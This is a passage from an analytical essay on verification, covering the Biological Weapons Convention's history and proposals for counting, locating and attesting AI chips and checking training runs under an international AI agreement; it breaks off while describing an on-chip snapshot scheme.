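The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose rather than by a list of organisms or machines. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a flask that is legal in a vaccine laboratory may be illegal in a weapons program.

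This rule has the great advantage of not going out of date. According to CBW Events, the chair of the August 2026 talks on the convention mentioned recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Nobody could have listed those viruses in 1972, but Article I covers them. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), recommends keeping the definition for this reason. It also identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the treaty's critical weakness.

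Article I mentions quantities but gives no numbers. During negotiations in the 1990s, Russia wanted lists of agents and thresholds for how much of each a state could hold. Western governments resisted, fearing that any threshold would make smaller stockpiles look legal. They had a good case for resisting, because a plutonium threshold is useful only when a state below it cannot easily get above it, and a state with a legal gram of bacteria could grow enough to exceed almost any limit within days.

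Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research, and governments have long disagreed about how far its ban on development covers it. A laboratory that makes a virus more dangerous to test a vaccine may be doing the same work a weapons scientist would do at that stage. Inspectors who understood every experiment might therefore still disagree about whether the work was legal.

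### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union showed how much a state could hide behind civilian work. It signed the convention in 1972 and became one of the treaty's three official custodians. At about the same time, it began greatly expanding its weapons program and placed much of the new work in Biopreparat, an organization that presented itself as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat did make medicines, but its institutes also developed agents for the military. The program as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

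In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because livestock in the region did catch anthrax. Western intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory but could not prove it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Scientists then mapped the cases and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The outbreak was probably the best physical evidence outsiders ever had of the Soviet biological weapons program, and it took 13 years to settle the cause.

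The fullest evidence came from people who had worked in the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what it was doing. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw production equipment, containment areas and test chambers on a scale they could not reconcile with civilian research. Their hosts denied any weapons work and offered peaceful explanations. Under a 1992 agreement, the United States, Britain and Russia began more visits to one another's sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s.

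Accounting for materials would have achieved little at these sites. The Soviet plan relied partly on factories that would start full production only when war threatened, so most of the time there might have been no large stock to find. The visiting experts learned more by asking whether the buildings suited their declared purpose. This persuaded them but did not force a confession, and they knew where to go only because a defector had told them.

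Few other states attempted anything on this scale. According to UNIDIR, about 25 states are thought to have had an offensive program in the past century, and most of these programs were small and short-lived. Outsiders identified many of them only after they had ended.

### What inspectors could track instead

The 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons and to the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of any way to check compliance. Later that year, the convention's members asked a group of government experts to study possible verification measures. Diplomats called the group VEREX, short for verification experts, and it met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993.

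The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) describes 21 verification measures. Twelve do not require entering a site, including satellite surveillance, declarations by governments, and monitoring of scientific publications and trade. The other nine take place on site and include interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring by instruments.

Under all of these measures, inspectors would look for ways in which a site, or a whole country, does not fit its declared purpose. They would not try to account for the quantity of the agent itself. The table below shows what inspectors could look for in the main objects that verifiers have proposed checking.

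| Object | What inspectors would look for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High-containment laboratories | More space or protection than the declared research needs | The government wants spare capacity for epidemics |
| Fermenters and other equipment | Capacity far above declared output | The plant is often idle, or its owner plans to expand |
| Staff | Training or vaccinations that do not match the declared work | Staff previously worked on other diseases |
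| Vaccine work | Fewer doses than the amount of culture should yield | Batches failed |
| Outbreaks | Disease in an unusual place, season or strain | The outbreak is natural |
| Trade | Purchases beyond plausible civilian need | The buyer ordered too much or resold some |

Suppose a vaccine plant declares that it makes 10 million doses a year, and each liter of culture yields 1,000 doses, so it needs 10,000 liters a year. Inspectors find a 2,000-liter fermenter that could complete 50 batches a year, or 100,000 liters, ten times what the plant needs. They would ask for batch records, sales figures and electricity bills. The owner might explain that the plant runs for only a few weeks each year, and the records might confirm this. Inspectors can therefore use the discrepancy to decide where to ask questions, but unlike 8 kg of missing plutonium, it doesn't correspond to any particular quantity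 of weapons.

The VEREX experts concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, and that some measures were inherently unable to distinguish permitted work from prohibited work. They also examined five combinations of measures and found that combining measures generally adds up their weaknesses as well as their strengths, though some combinations achieve more than their measures would separately. They paired declarations with other measures most often. This makes sense because a declaration lets visitors look for contradictions between it and what they find, rather than only describe what is there.

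The experts also noted that many measures would depend on agreed lists of agents, which they thought would be difficult to draw up. A ban doesn't need a list, but factory managers need one to know which organisms to report.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already exchange some of this information through annual forms. The forms have covered high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks since 1987, and members later added vaccine plants and biodefense programs. Only around half of the members submit the forms in a typical year, and no inspectors check the contents.

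### Iraq's growth medium

UNSCOM, the commission that the UN Security Council created to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War, tested one of these measures in practice. Its inspectors used trade records to calculate how much growth medium Iraq had bought. Laboratories grow bacteria in this nutrient mixture, which doesn't multiply as the bacteria do, and a kilogram of it can feed only so much growth. The amount a country has acquired therefore sets a rough upper limit on the bacteria it can have grown, which lets inspectors do something like a material balance.

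UNSCOM's inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main plant for producing biological agents, in 1991. Iraq told them the plant made animal feed, and for several years they could not prove otherwise. They made more progress after foreign suppliers provided details of their sales. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported to the Security Council that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988 alone.

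Iraq said that the 39 tonnes of growth medium were for diagnosing infections in hospitals. But UNSCOM calculated that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate, the supply would have lasted about 195 years, and the medium keeps for only a few years. Much of it had also arrived in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small containers because the medium spoils once opened. Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes, and Iraq said that rioters had destroyed the missing 17 tonnes after the war.

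After the growth medium exposed its program, Iraq admitted on July 1, 1995, that it had produced biological agents for military purposes, but denied having put them into weapons. It conceded that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan that August.

The method worked largely because Iraq's civilian demand was so small that the excess was about 200 times a normal year's use. Iraq had also bought the medium abroad, from companies that kept records. Revill and colleagues quote the view that understanding global trade was critical to UNSCOM's biological work. The Security Council had given the inspectors exceptional powers and was keeping sanctions on Iraq until it disarmed, so Iraq could not simply refuse to answer.

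Few other countries meet these conditions. Suppose a country with a large biotechnology industry uses 5,000 tonnes of such medium a year, and inspectors can establish the total to within 1%. Their uncertainty would be 50 tonnes, more than all the medium Iraq imported in 1988. A country that makes its own medium would also leave no import records. The method does not work for viruses, which grow only inside living cells. It is therefore most promising for a small state that has little biotechnology and imports most of its supplies, but a large purchase by such a state might attract attention anyway.

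Iraq never fully accounted for the missing 17 tonnes of growth medium, and in 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments used estimates of what it could have produced to argue that Iraq still had hidden stocks. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no such stocks and judged that Iraq had probably destroyed them in the early 1990s. Although the discrepancy was good evidence in 1995 that Iraq had lied about its past, it was a poor guide to what Iraq still possessed in 2003. Revill and colleagues write that the war and its aftermath damaged the reputation of intrusive arms control and made some governments more skeptical of later accusations.

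### The draft protocol

The members of the convention met in 1994 to consider the VEREX findings and created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, called for measures that would cover all relevant facilities and be reliable, cost-effective and as unintrusive as possible. These aims were bound to conflict, because inspectors can usually conclude less from a less intrusive inspection.

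The group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. The chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise in 2001, when the working text still contained more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets marking disputed wording. His draft protocol would have created an international organization with three main sources of information.

The draft would have required states to declare certain sites and activities each year. Declaration triggers, the features that would oblige a state to report a site, included biodefense work, the highest level of containment, vaccine production and some kinds of work with listed agents. The list determined only what states would have had to report, so the general purpose criterion still defined what was illegal.

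The organization would then have visited some declared sites, chosen at random, with advance notice. These visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations, and the host would have had considerable control over what visitors saw. Other procedures would have let members ask about a doubtful declaration and, if letters and meetings failed to settle the matter, propose a visit.

A member that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or a particular facility. A facility investigation would have needed a majority vote of the organization's executive council. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council votes to stop it.

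### Why the United States refused

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes could not save it. Donald Mahley, its chief negotiator, argued that the protocol would not make the convention verifiable and would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons. A cheating state could declare its legitimate laboratories, open them to visitors and do the prohibited work elsewhere. It could also do the prohibited work at a declared site and remove the evidence before a visit.

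The American government also had secrets to protect. Visitors to a biodefense laboratory might learn which agents the country could not defend against, and visitors to a drug company might learn how it made a valuable product. The American pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries had lobbied hard on this point. Nikita Smidovich, a former UNSCOM inspector whom Revill and colleagues quote, thinks that chemical companies had accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over their industry's role in chemical weapons, which biotechnology companies did not feel.

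Supporters replied that Mahley was applying the wrong standard. The protocol would have forced a cheating state to keep up a false story in front of specialists for years, in its declarations, during visits and in answers to questions, and each new lie would have been another chance to make a mistake. It would not have proved any state innocent. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2016), a network of European think tanks, has similarly argued that verification in this field cannot be expected to give yes-or-no answers.

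The supporters also had some evidence that inspections could protect trade secrets. During the VEREX study, the Netherlands and Canada held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that the visitors had not compromised commercial confidentiality. The trials used versions of managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits so that a site can protect secrets unrelated to compliance. But both sides cooperated in these trials, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if inspectors were trying to learn trade secrets or hosts wanted an excuse to withhold access.

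The Soviet case partly supports both sides. Biopreparat's largest institutes had containment and production equipment that would probably have triggered declarations, so Moscow would have had to describe the institutes falsely or omit them, and either would have given foreign governments something to check. But when foreign experts visited in 1991, with far better information than a randomly chosen team would have had, their hosts still managed to explain away what the visitors saw.

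In September 2001, six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small production plant from commercially available equipment to find out whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. The plant made only harmless substitutes for biological agents. The project supported the American argument that inspectors would struggle to find small facilities, but critics took it as evidence that the government was avoiding declarations because some of its own biodefense work would be awkward to explain.

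The United States was probably right that the protocol would have failed to catch a careful cheat, but that doesn't show that having no protocol was better. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the negotiations, think it is far from clear that the 2001 text would have significantly improved confidence in compliance. They also note that the negotiators designed it to detect programs large enough to matter on a battlefield. Most programs known to historians were better suited to small covert operations, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans that autumn contained only a tiny amount of material.

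Without a protocol, members have few ways to deal with an accusation. They can consult one another, as Cuba and the United States did in 1997, or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. Russia did both in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Ukraine and the United States denied it, and most outside observers saw the claim as an excuse for Russia's invasion. The consultations ended without agreement, and the council voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation. Inspectors with a right to visit the laboratories might have answered the charge more convincingly.

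### Recent proposals

Governments returned to the subject in 2022, when the convention's Ninth Review Conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty. Verification is one of its seven topics. UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* (2023) points out that the members have not agreed on what verification would mean under the convention. Some are thinking of routine visits to declared sites, and others mainly of investigating suspected violations. Revill reports that the United States still doubts the value of routine inspections.

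The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated in October, recommended that a new group, open to all members, write a verification system, which the working group has not tried to do itself. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site measures, ways to investigate accusations quickly, and whether the convention needs its own organization. The draft also encouraged states to hold more trial inspections with industry.

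In August 2026 the Netherlands brokered a compromise on what the new group should discuss. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, delegates accepted three broad subjects that follow the structure of Article I: prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. The wording allows almost any approach. Delegates evidently regard quantities as worth discussing, but the compromise does not specify how anyone would verify them.

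Outside experts have tried to be more specific. The International Science Council (2025) proposed a framework that would define in advance which events could trigger an investigation and sort biological incidents into categories. Agreeing on triggers beforehand would make it harder for a government to dismiss an investigation as a political attack. NTI proposes judging a state by indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Including negligence is useful because inspectors may be able to show that a government failed to supervise a laboratory even when they cannot show what its scientists intended.

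Revill and colleagues recommend a new version of the VEREX study because verification tools have improved a great deal. In the early 1990s, commercial satellite images showed details no finer than about 5 to 10 meters, and hundreds of commercial satellites now orbit the earth. Online databases make it easier to follow trade and scientific publications. Microbial forensics, which compares the genetic material of related samples, may help investigators trace an outbreak to its source. These tools should make it easier to notice something odd about a site, but they do much less to establish the site's purpose.

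### The talks in late 2026

The working group takes decisions by consensus, so a single country can block its report. A session in December 2025 closed without a final text, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and the chair scheduled an extra session for February 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft, according to the convention's support staff. That figure includes passages accepted only in informal meetings, and no part of the text is final until delegates adopt all of it.

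The percentage also understates the difficulty of the remaining work. Delegates were still arguing over whether a verification arrangement could be "legally-binding", a phrase the United States questioned in August. India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. CBW Events also lists disputes over trade restrictions, the role of consensus in future bodies and the powers of the annual meeting. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

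The last session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, with four more days to finish the report. Guterres urged delegates by video to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. On the opening day, delegates were still discussing a path toward stronger verification.

Even a successful session would only lead to another negotiation. The report would go to a review conference in 2027, which could set up the new group on verification. Under the October 2025 draft, that group would report to the following review conference, expected in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Inspectors would therefore be unlikely to visit anything under a new agreement before the 2030s.

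Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process risked "imploding" without agreement. A few delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons but not their production or possession, so investigators would have a reason to act only after someone had alleged an attack.

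## How AI chips could be counted and located

AI chips are much easier to inspect than bacteria. They don't multiply or occur in nature, and factories make them as separate items that inspectors could count, as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor.

### Why proposals start with chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips working together. The chips are expensive, and few companies make them. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied about 65% of the new computing capacity from the five main designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei supplied the rest. Most of these designers rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their chips, so inspectors could start with the records of a few firms.

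Another approach is to look for data centers, which use a lot of power and are hard to hide when they are large. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect tracking chips to be more reliable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They argue that secret data centers may be hard to detect, and that better distributed training, which splits one job across several sites, will let many small data centers do the work of a large one.

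### How many chips there are

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. For its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

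The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. It also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued through 2026, the world had roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by December.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that customs records suggest 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover about four fifths of the world's stock.

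These figures are too rough for detecting cheating, so inspectors would need a record of every chip. Most of Epoch's sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and even a 5% error in a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents would be 2 million.

### A chip registry, step by step

No international registry of AI chips exists. If governments created one, it would work much like nuclear accounting, but in whole numbers.

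Counting would begin at the factory, which would record each finished chip's serial number, model and speed. Ideally, each chip would also contain a secret cryptographic key for proving its identity. Inspectors could compare the number of chips recorded with the silicon and memory the factory had used, much as UNSCOM compared Iraq's growth medium with the needs of its hospitals.

Next, every seller would report who bought the chip and where it was going. This is difficult because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. The report concerns US export controls, but an international registry would need the same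 arrangement.

Inspectors would then visit data centers and compare a random sample of chips with the list. For each site, the number of chips should be:

chips present = opening stock + chips received − chips shipped − chips confirmed destroyed

The last term would need the most care. If 3% of the chips at a site with 100,000 failed each year, the operator would write off 3,000 chips annually. If inspectors took the operator's word for these failures, the operator could divert working chips by reporting them as broken. Inspectors would have to see each failed chip, or its remains, before deleting its entry.

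Any gap between the number of chips on record and the number counted would need an explanation. For example, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove that Megaspeed sent chips to China, but it is a clear reason to investigate.

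### How many chips inspectors must check

The formula for sampling cans of plutonium, n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), also works for chips. Suppose a data center declares 100,000 chips (N) and inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing the violation (β). The number they must check (n) depends on how many chips are missing (d):

| Chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
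| 16 | about 17,100 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Three hundred checks is a modest amount of work for such a large site. The same number would detect a 1% loss from a much larger stock, but 1% of that stock can be a dangerous number of chips. If the world had 20 million AI chips, 1% would be 200,000. That many H100s would have matched the largest data center in the world in early 2025, according to Epoch AI.

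An agreement would therefore need an absolute threshold, like the IAEA's significant quantity. To detect the loss of 10,000 chips from 20 million, inspectors would need to check only about 6,000, if they could choose from the whole list. The threshold should be in H100-equivalents, because a state needs fewer chips as chips get faster. If the chips at the 100,000-chip site were TPUv7s, 1,000 H100-equivalents would be only 435 chips, and inspectors would need to check nearly 690.

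The formula also works only if inspectors can tell whether a chip is the one on the list. Someone could copy a printed serial number onto a slower or broken chip, so inspectors could instead have the chip sign a random message with its built-in key, then run a short speed test. They would also have to prevent an operator from moving chips between sites to have them counted twice, perhaps by visiting several sites at once, as nuclear inspectors do.

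If the chips could respond to such requests over a network, a computer could check all of them, and inspectors would need to examine a sample only to confirm that the responses came from the right machines. But sampling the declared chips would not reveal chips that were never registered.

### Looking for undeclared data centers

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. A site with 100,000 H100s would therefore need about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. It would also need a substation and large cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.

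Outsiders can already estimate the size of some large sites in China. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Smaller sites are much less conspicuous. Five thousand H100s need about 7 megawatts and a thousand need about 1.4, which is not unusual for a factory. A satellite image won't show whether a building contains AI chips or ordinary servers. Electricity records might help, but in many countries the government under inspection also controls the power company.

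Trade records can add evidence from outside the country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs offices sometimes record the same goods differently, so the gap is weaker evidence than a missing serial number.

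MIRI has also drafted a treaty to halt work toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would combine power and supply records with intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Whistleblowers may be especially valuable, since informants exposed the secret programs in Iran and the Soviet Union, and a large AI project needs many skilled people, any of whom might reveal it.

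### Chips that report their location

Inspectors could start visiting data centers as soon as governments let them in. Several groups have proposed having chips report their own location, so that inspectors would need to make fewer visits.

The leading design uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time, t. If v is the speed of the signal, then:

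distance to the chip ≤ v × t / 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km from it. Slow equipment can only make the chip seem farther away. A chip in Beijing, more than 4,000 km from Singapore, couldn't reply to a server in Singapore that quickly.

This method gives only the chip's maximum distance from the server, but if the server is in the right place, that is enough to show that the chip is outside a forbidden country. It fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another machine could then reply in the chip's place. A missing reply could mean that the chip is stolen, broken or switched off, so someone may have to go and check.

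CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and satellite positioning. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, one of them tells Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed signals met all their criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. But they warn in their report that timed signals have significant shortcomings, and they expect the signals mainly to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs.

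Timed signals may compare less favorably under a treaty. CSET was considering smugglers, whereas treaty inspectors would face governments that could spend years trying to extract keys from chips they own. Inspectors would probably have to rely more on physical inspections.

### What chips can prove about themselves

Location reporting is one use of attestation, in which hardware sends a cryptographically signed report about its identity, state or use. Nvidia already sells chips with part of this technology, a feature called Confidential Computing, which can restrict a chip to approved code while keeping the data private. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced government.

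More secure versions exist only as designs. One proposal, FlexHEG, would put a secure processor beside each AI chip to check the chip's activity. Both might sit inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. They wrote that most of the verification methods they examined would need years of research.

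Attestation is only as reliable as the cryptography it uses. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk, according to McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations article *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

### US legislation and Nvidia's software

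The United States may soon require location checks to enforce its own export controls, rather than a treaty. It has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

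As of early December, negotiators were considering whether to include the bill in the annual defense bill, with a final text expected that month, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, so it does not guarantee that chips will report their location. She also rightly objects that it calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can arrange for the right chips to be there.

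The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

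Nvidia's chief executive later told the Senate, in the December 3 *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the company had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. The statement does not explain how the software works, so outsiders cannot judge how much it would help an inspectorate. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can follow a shipment, but they may not help once someone unpacks the chips.

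### How many chips smugglers have moved

At the same hearing, Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never before acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

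Huang did not say how many chips had reached China. McGuire considers this the most important thing the hearings could have established.

The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which puts the total smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the country's computing capacity. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two methods:

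- It added up the chips in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave about 530,000.
- It multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold, which gave about 700,000.

The two results are reassuringly close, but they are not entirely independent because some cases appear in both. The first method also relies on a guess that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling. Epoch based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%.

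This uncertainty would be a serious problem for an agreement that required China to declare its chips. China could report 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents or 1.5 million, and either figure would fall within Epoch's range. Inspectors who accepted the lower figure could miss more than a million. The first declaration would be the hardest to check because nobody would have reported these chips to a registry when they changed hands.

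The US government has tried to close some smuggling routes with a rule, issued on November 16, 2026, that requires licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule should make future smuggling harder, but it does not locate the chips already in China.

### Other gaps in the count

A new registry would miss smuggled chips and the millions of others that companies have sold legally without reporting where they went afterward. Rapid growth makes this gap less serious, since a stock that triples in a year consists mostly of new chips. But a treaty that slowed chip production would make the old chips matter for longer.

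Hidden chips lose much of their value with time. They generally last for several years, and newer chips outperform them well before they fail. Plutonium from the 1970s can still be used in a bomb, but a chip hidden today may be of little use in ten years unless better algorithms let its owner do more with it.

New manufacturers are a more lasting problem. Huawei supplied only about 3% of the capacity that the five main designers shipped in late 2025, but China is trying to build an industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. A registry that relied on TSMC's records would miss chips made in Chinese factories, so inspectors would need access to those factories too.

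Consumer hardware is even harder to track. Gaming graphics cards can also run and train AI models, though less efficiently, and there are far too many for inspectors to visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest defining certain processors as AI chips and excluding the rest, as US export controls do. This is practical, but it leaves the excluded processors untracked, a gap that could grow as ordinary hardware improves.

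Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects more broadly that small models are becoming more useful, developers are finding ways to manage with fewer advanced chips, and the illicit market is growing faster than the controls. It concludes that others will get around any single point of control. That is a good reason to combine chip counts with other checks, but for now a state would struggle to build a leading model without thousands of advanced chips.

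### How small a cluster to monitor

An agreement would also have to set the largest cluster, or group of connected chips, that a person or company could keep without monitoring. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two standard servers, so a university department with three such servers would have to move its chips to a monitored site.

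Governments have considered much looser thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. It did not limit the size of these clusters. Between these extremes, Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor sites of that size or smaller.

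The choice of minimum cluster size largely determines how much work inspectors would have. Forty million H100-equivalents could fill at most 800 clusters of 50,000 chips, 8,000 clusters of 5,000, or 2.5 million clusters of 16. The real numbers would be much lower, because large data centers hold many times the minimum. For comparison, the IAEA does field work at only about 1,300 locations.

MIRI's limit is probably too strict for a first agreement. A state could hide 16 chips almost anywhere, and at a declared site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 17,100 to have a 95% chance of noticing that 16 were missing. MIRI accepts that governments are not ready for its draft and proposes introducing the controls in stages. A threshold of a few thousand chips would be much easier to enforce, but a state could legally keep many clusters just below it and use them together if distributed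 training works well enough.

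## How a training run could be checked

A complete registry would show inspectors where every AI chip is, but not how it is being used. A cluster can serve customers one day and train a prohibited model the next, with the same chips, cables and cooling. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that even a harmful training run may look just like a harmless one from outside, because the two may differ only in their code and data.

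Inspectors can't check a training run by examining the building afterward. Uranium enrichment sheds particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth long after the work has stopped, but a computation leaves only waste heat and files, and the operator can delete the files. Inspectors therefore have to collect evidence while the chips are running, or require the operator to keep records and then test whether they are true.

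### Turning a threshold into chips and days

Most proposals set their limits in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

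Inspectors can convert these numbers into hardware. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that a training run gets 40% of that. With 86,400 seconds in a day:

chip-days = FLOP ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400)

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, and a run of 10^22 takes about 290. The table shows how long different clusters would need.

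| H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 128 | 2.3 days | 7.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The times in the bottom row are theoretical, because nobody could divide such a small job efficiently among 100,000 chips. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who trained at that precision with 50% utilization would need only about 11,600 chip-days for the larger run.

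MIRI chose 16 chips as the largest cluster that could go unmonitored because its owner would need five years to break the ban. At a large site, inspectors would have to be very precise. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 3 million chip-days each month, and 1% of that is enough for a prohibited run.

### Snapshots from inside the chip

Shavit's proposal is to have the chips themselves collect the evidence, in four steps:

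1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses its work and copies the part of the model in its memory. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and stores the hash where the owner cannot edit it.
2. The developer keeps the copy, together with a transcript of the training run. The transcript contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and versions of the model saved along the way.
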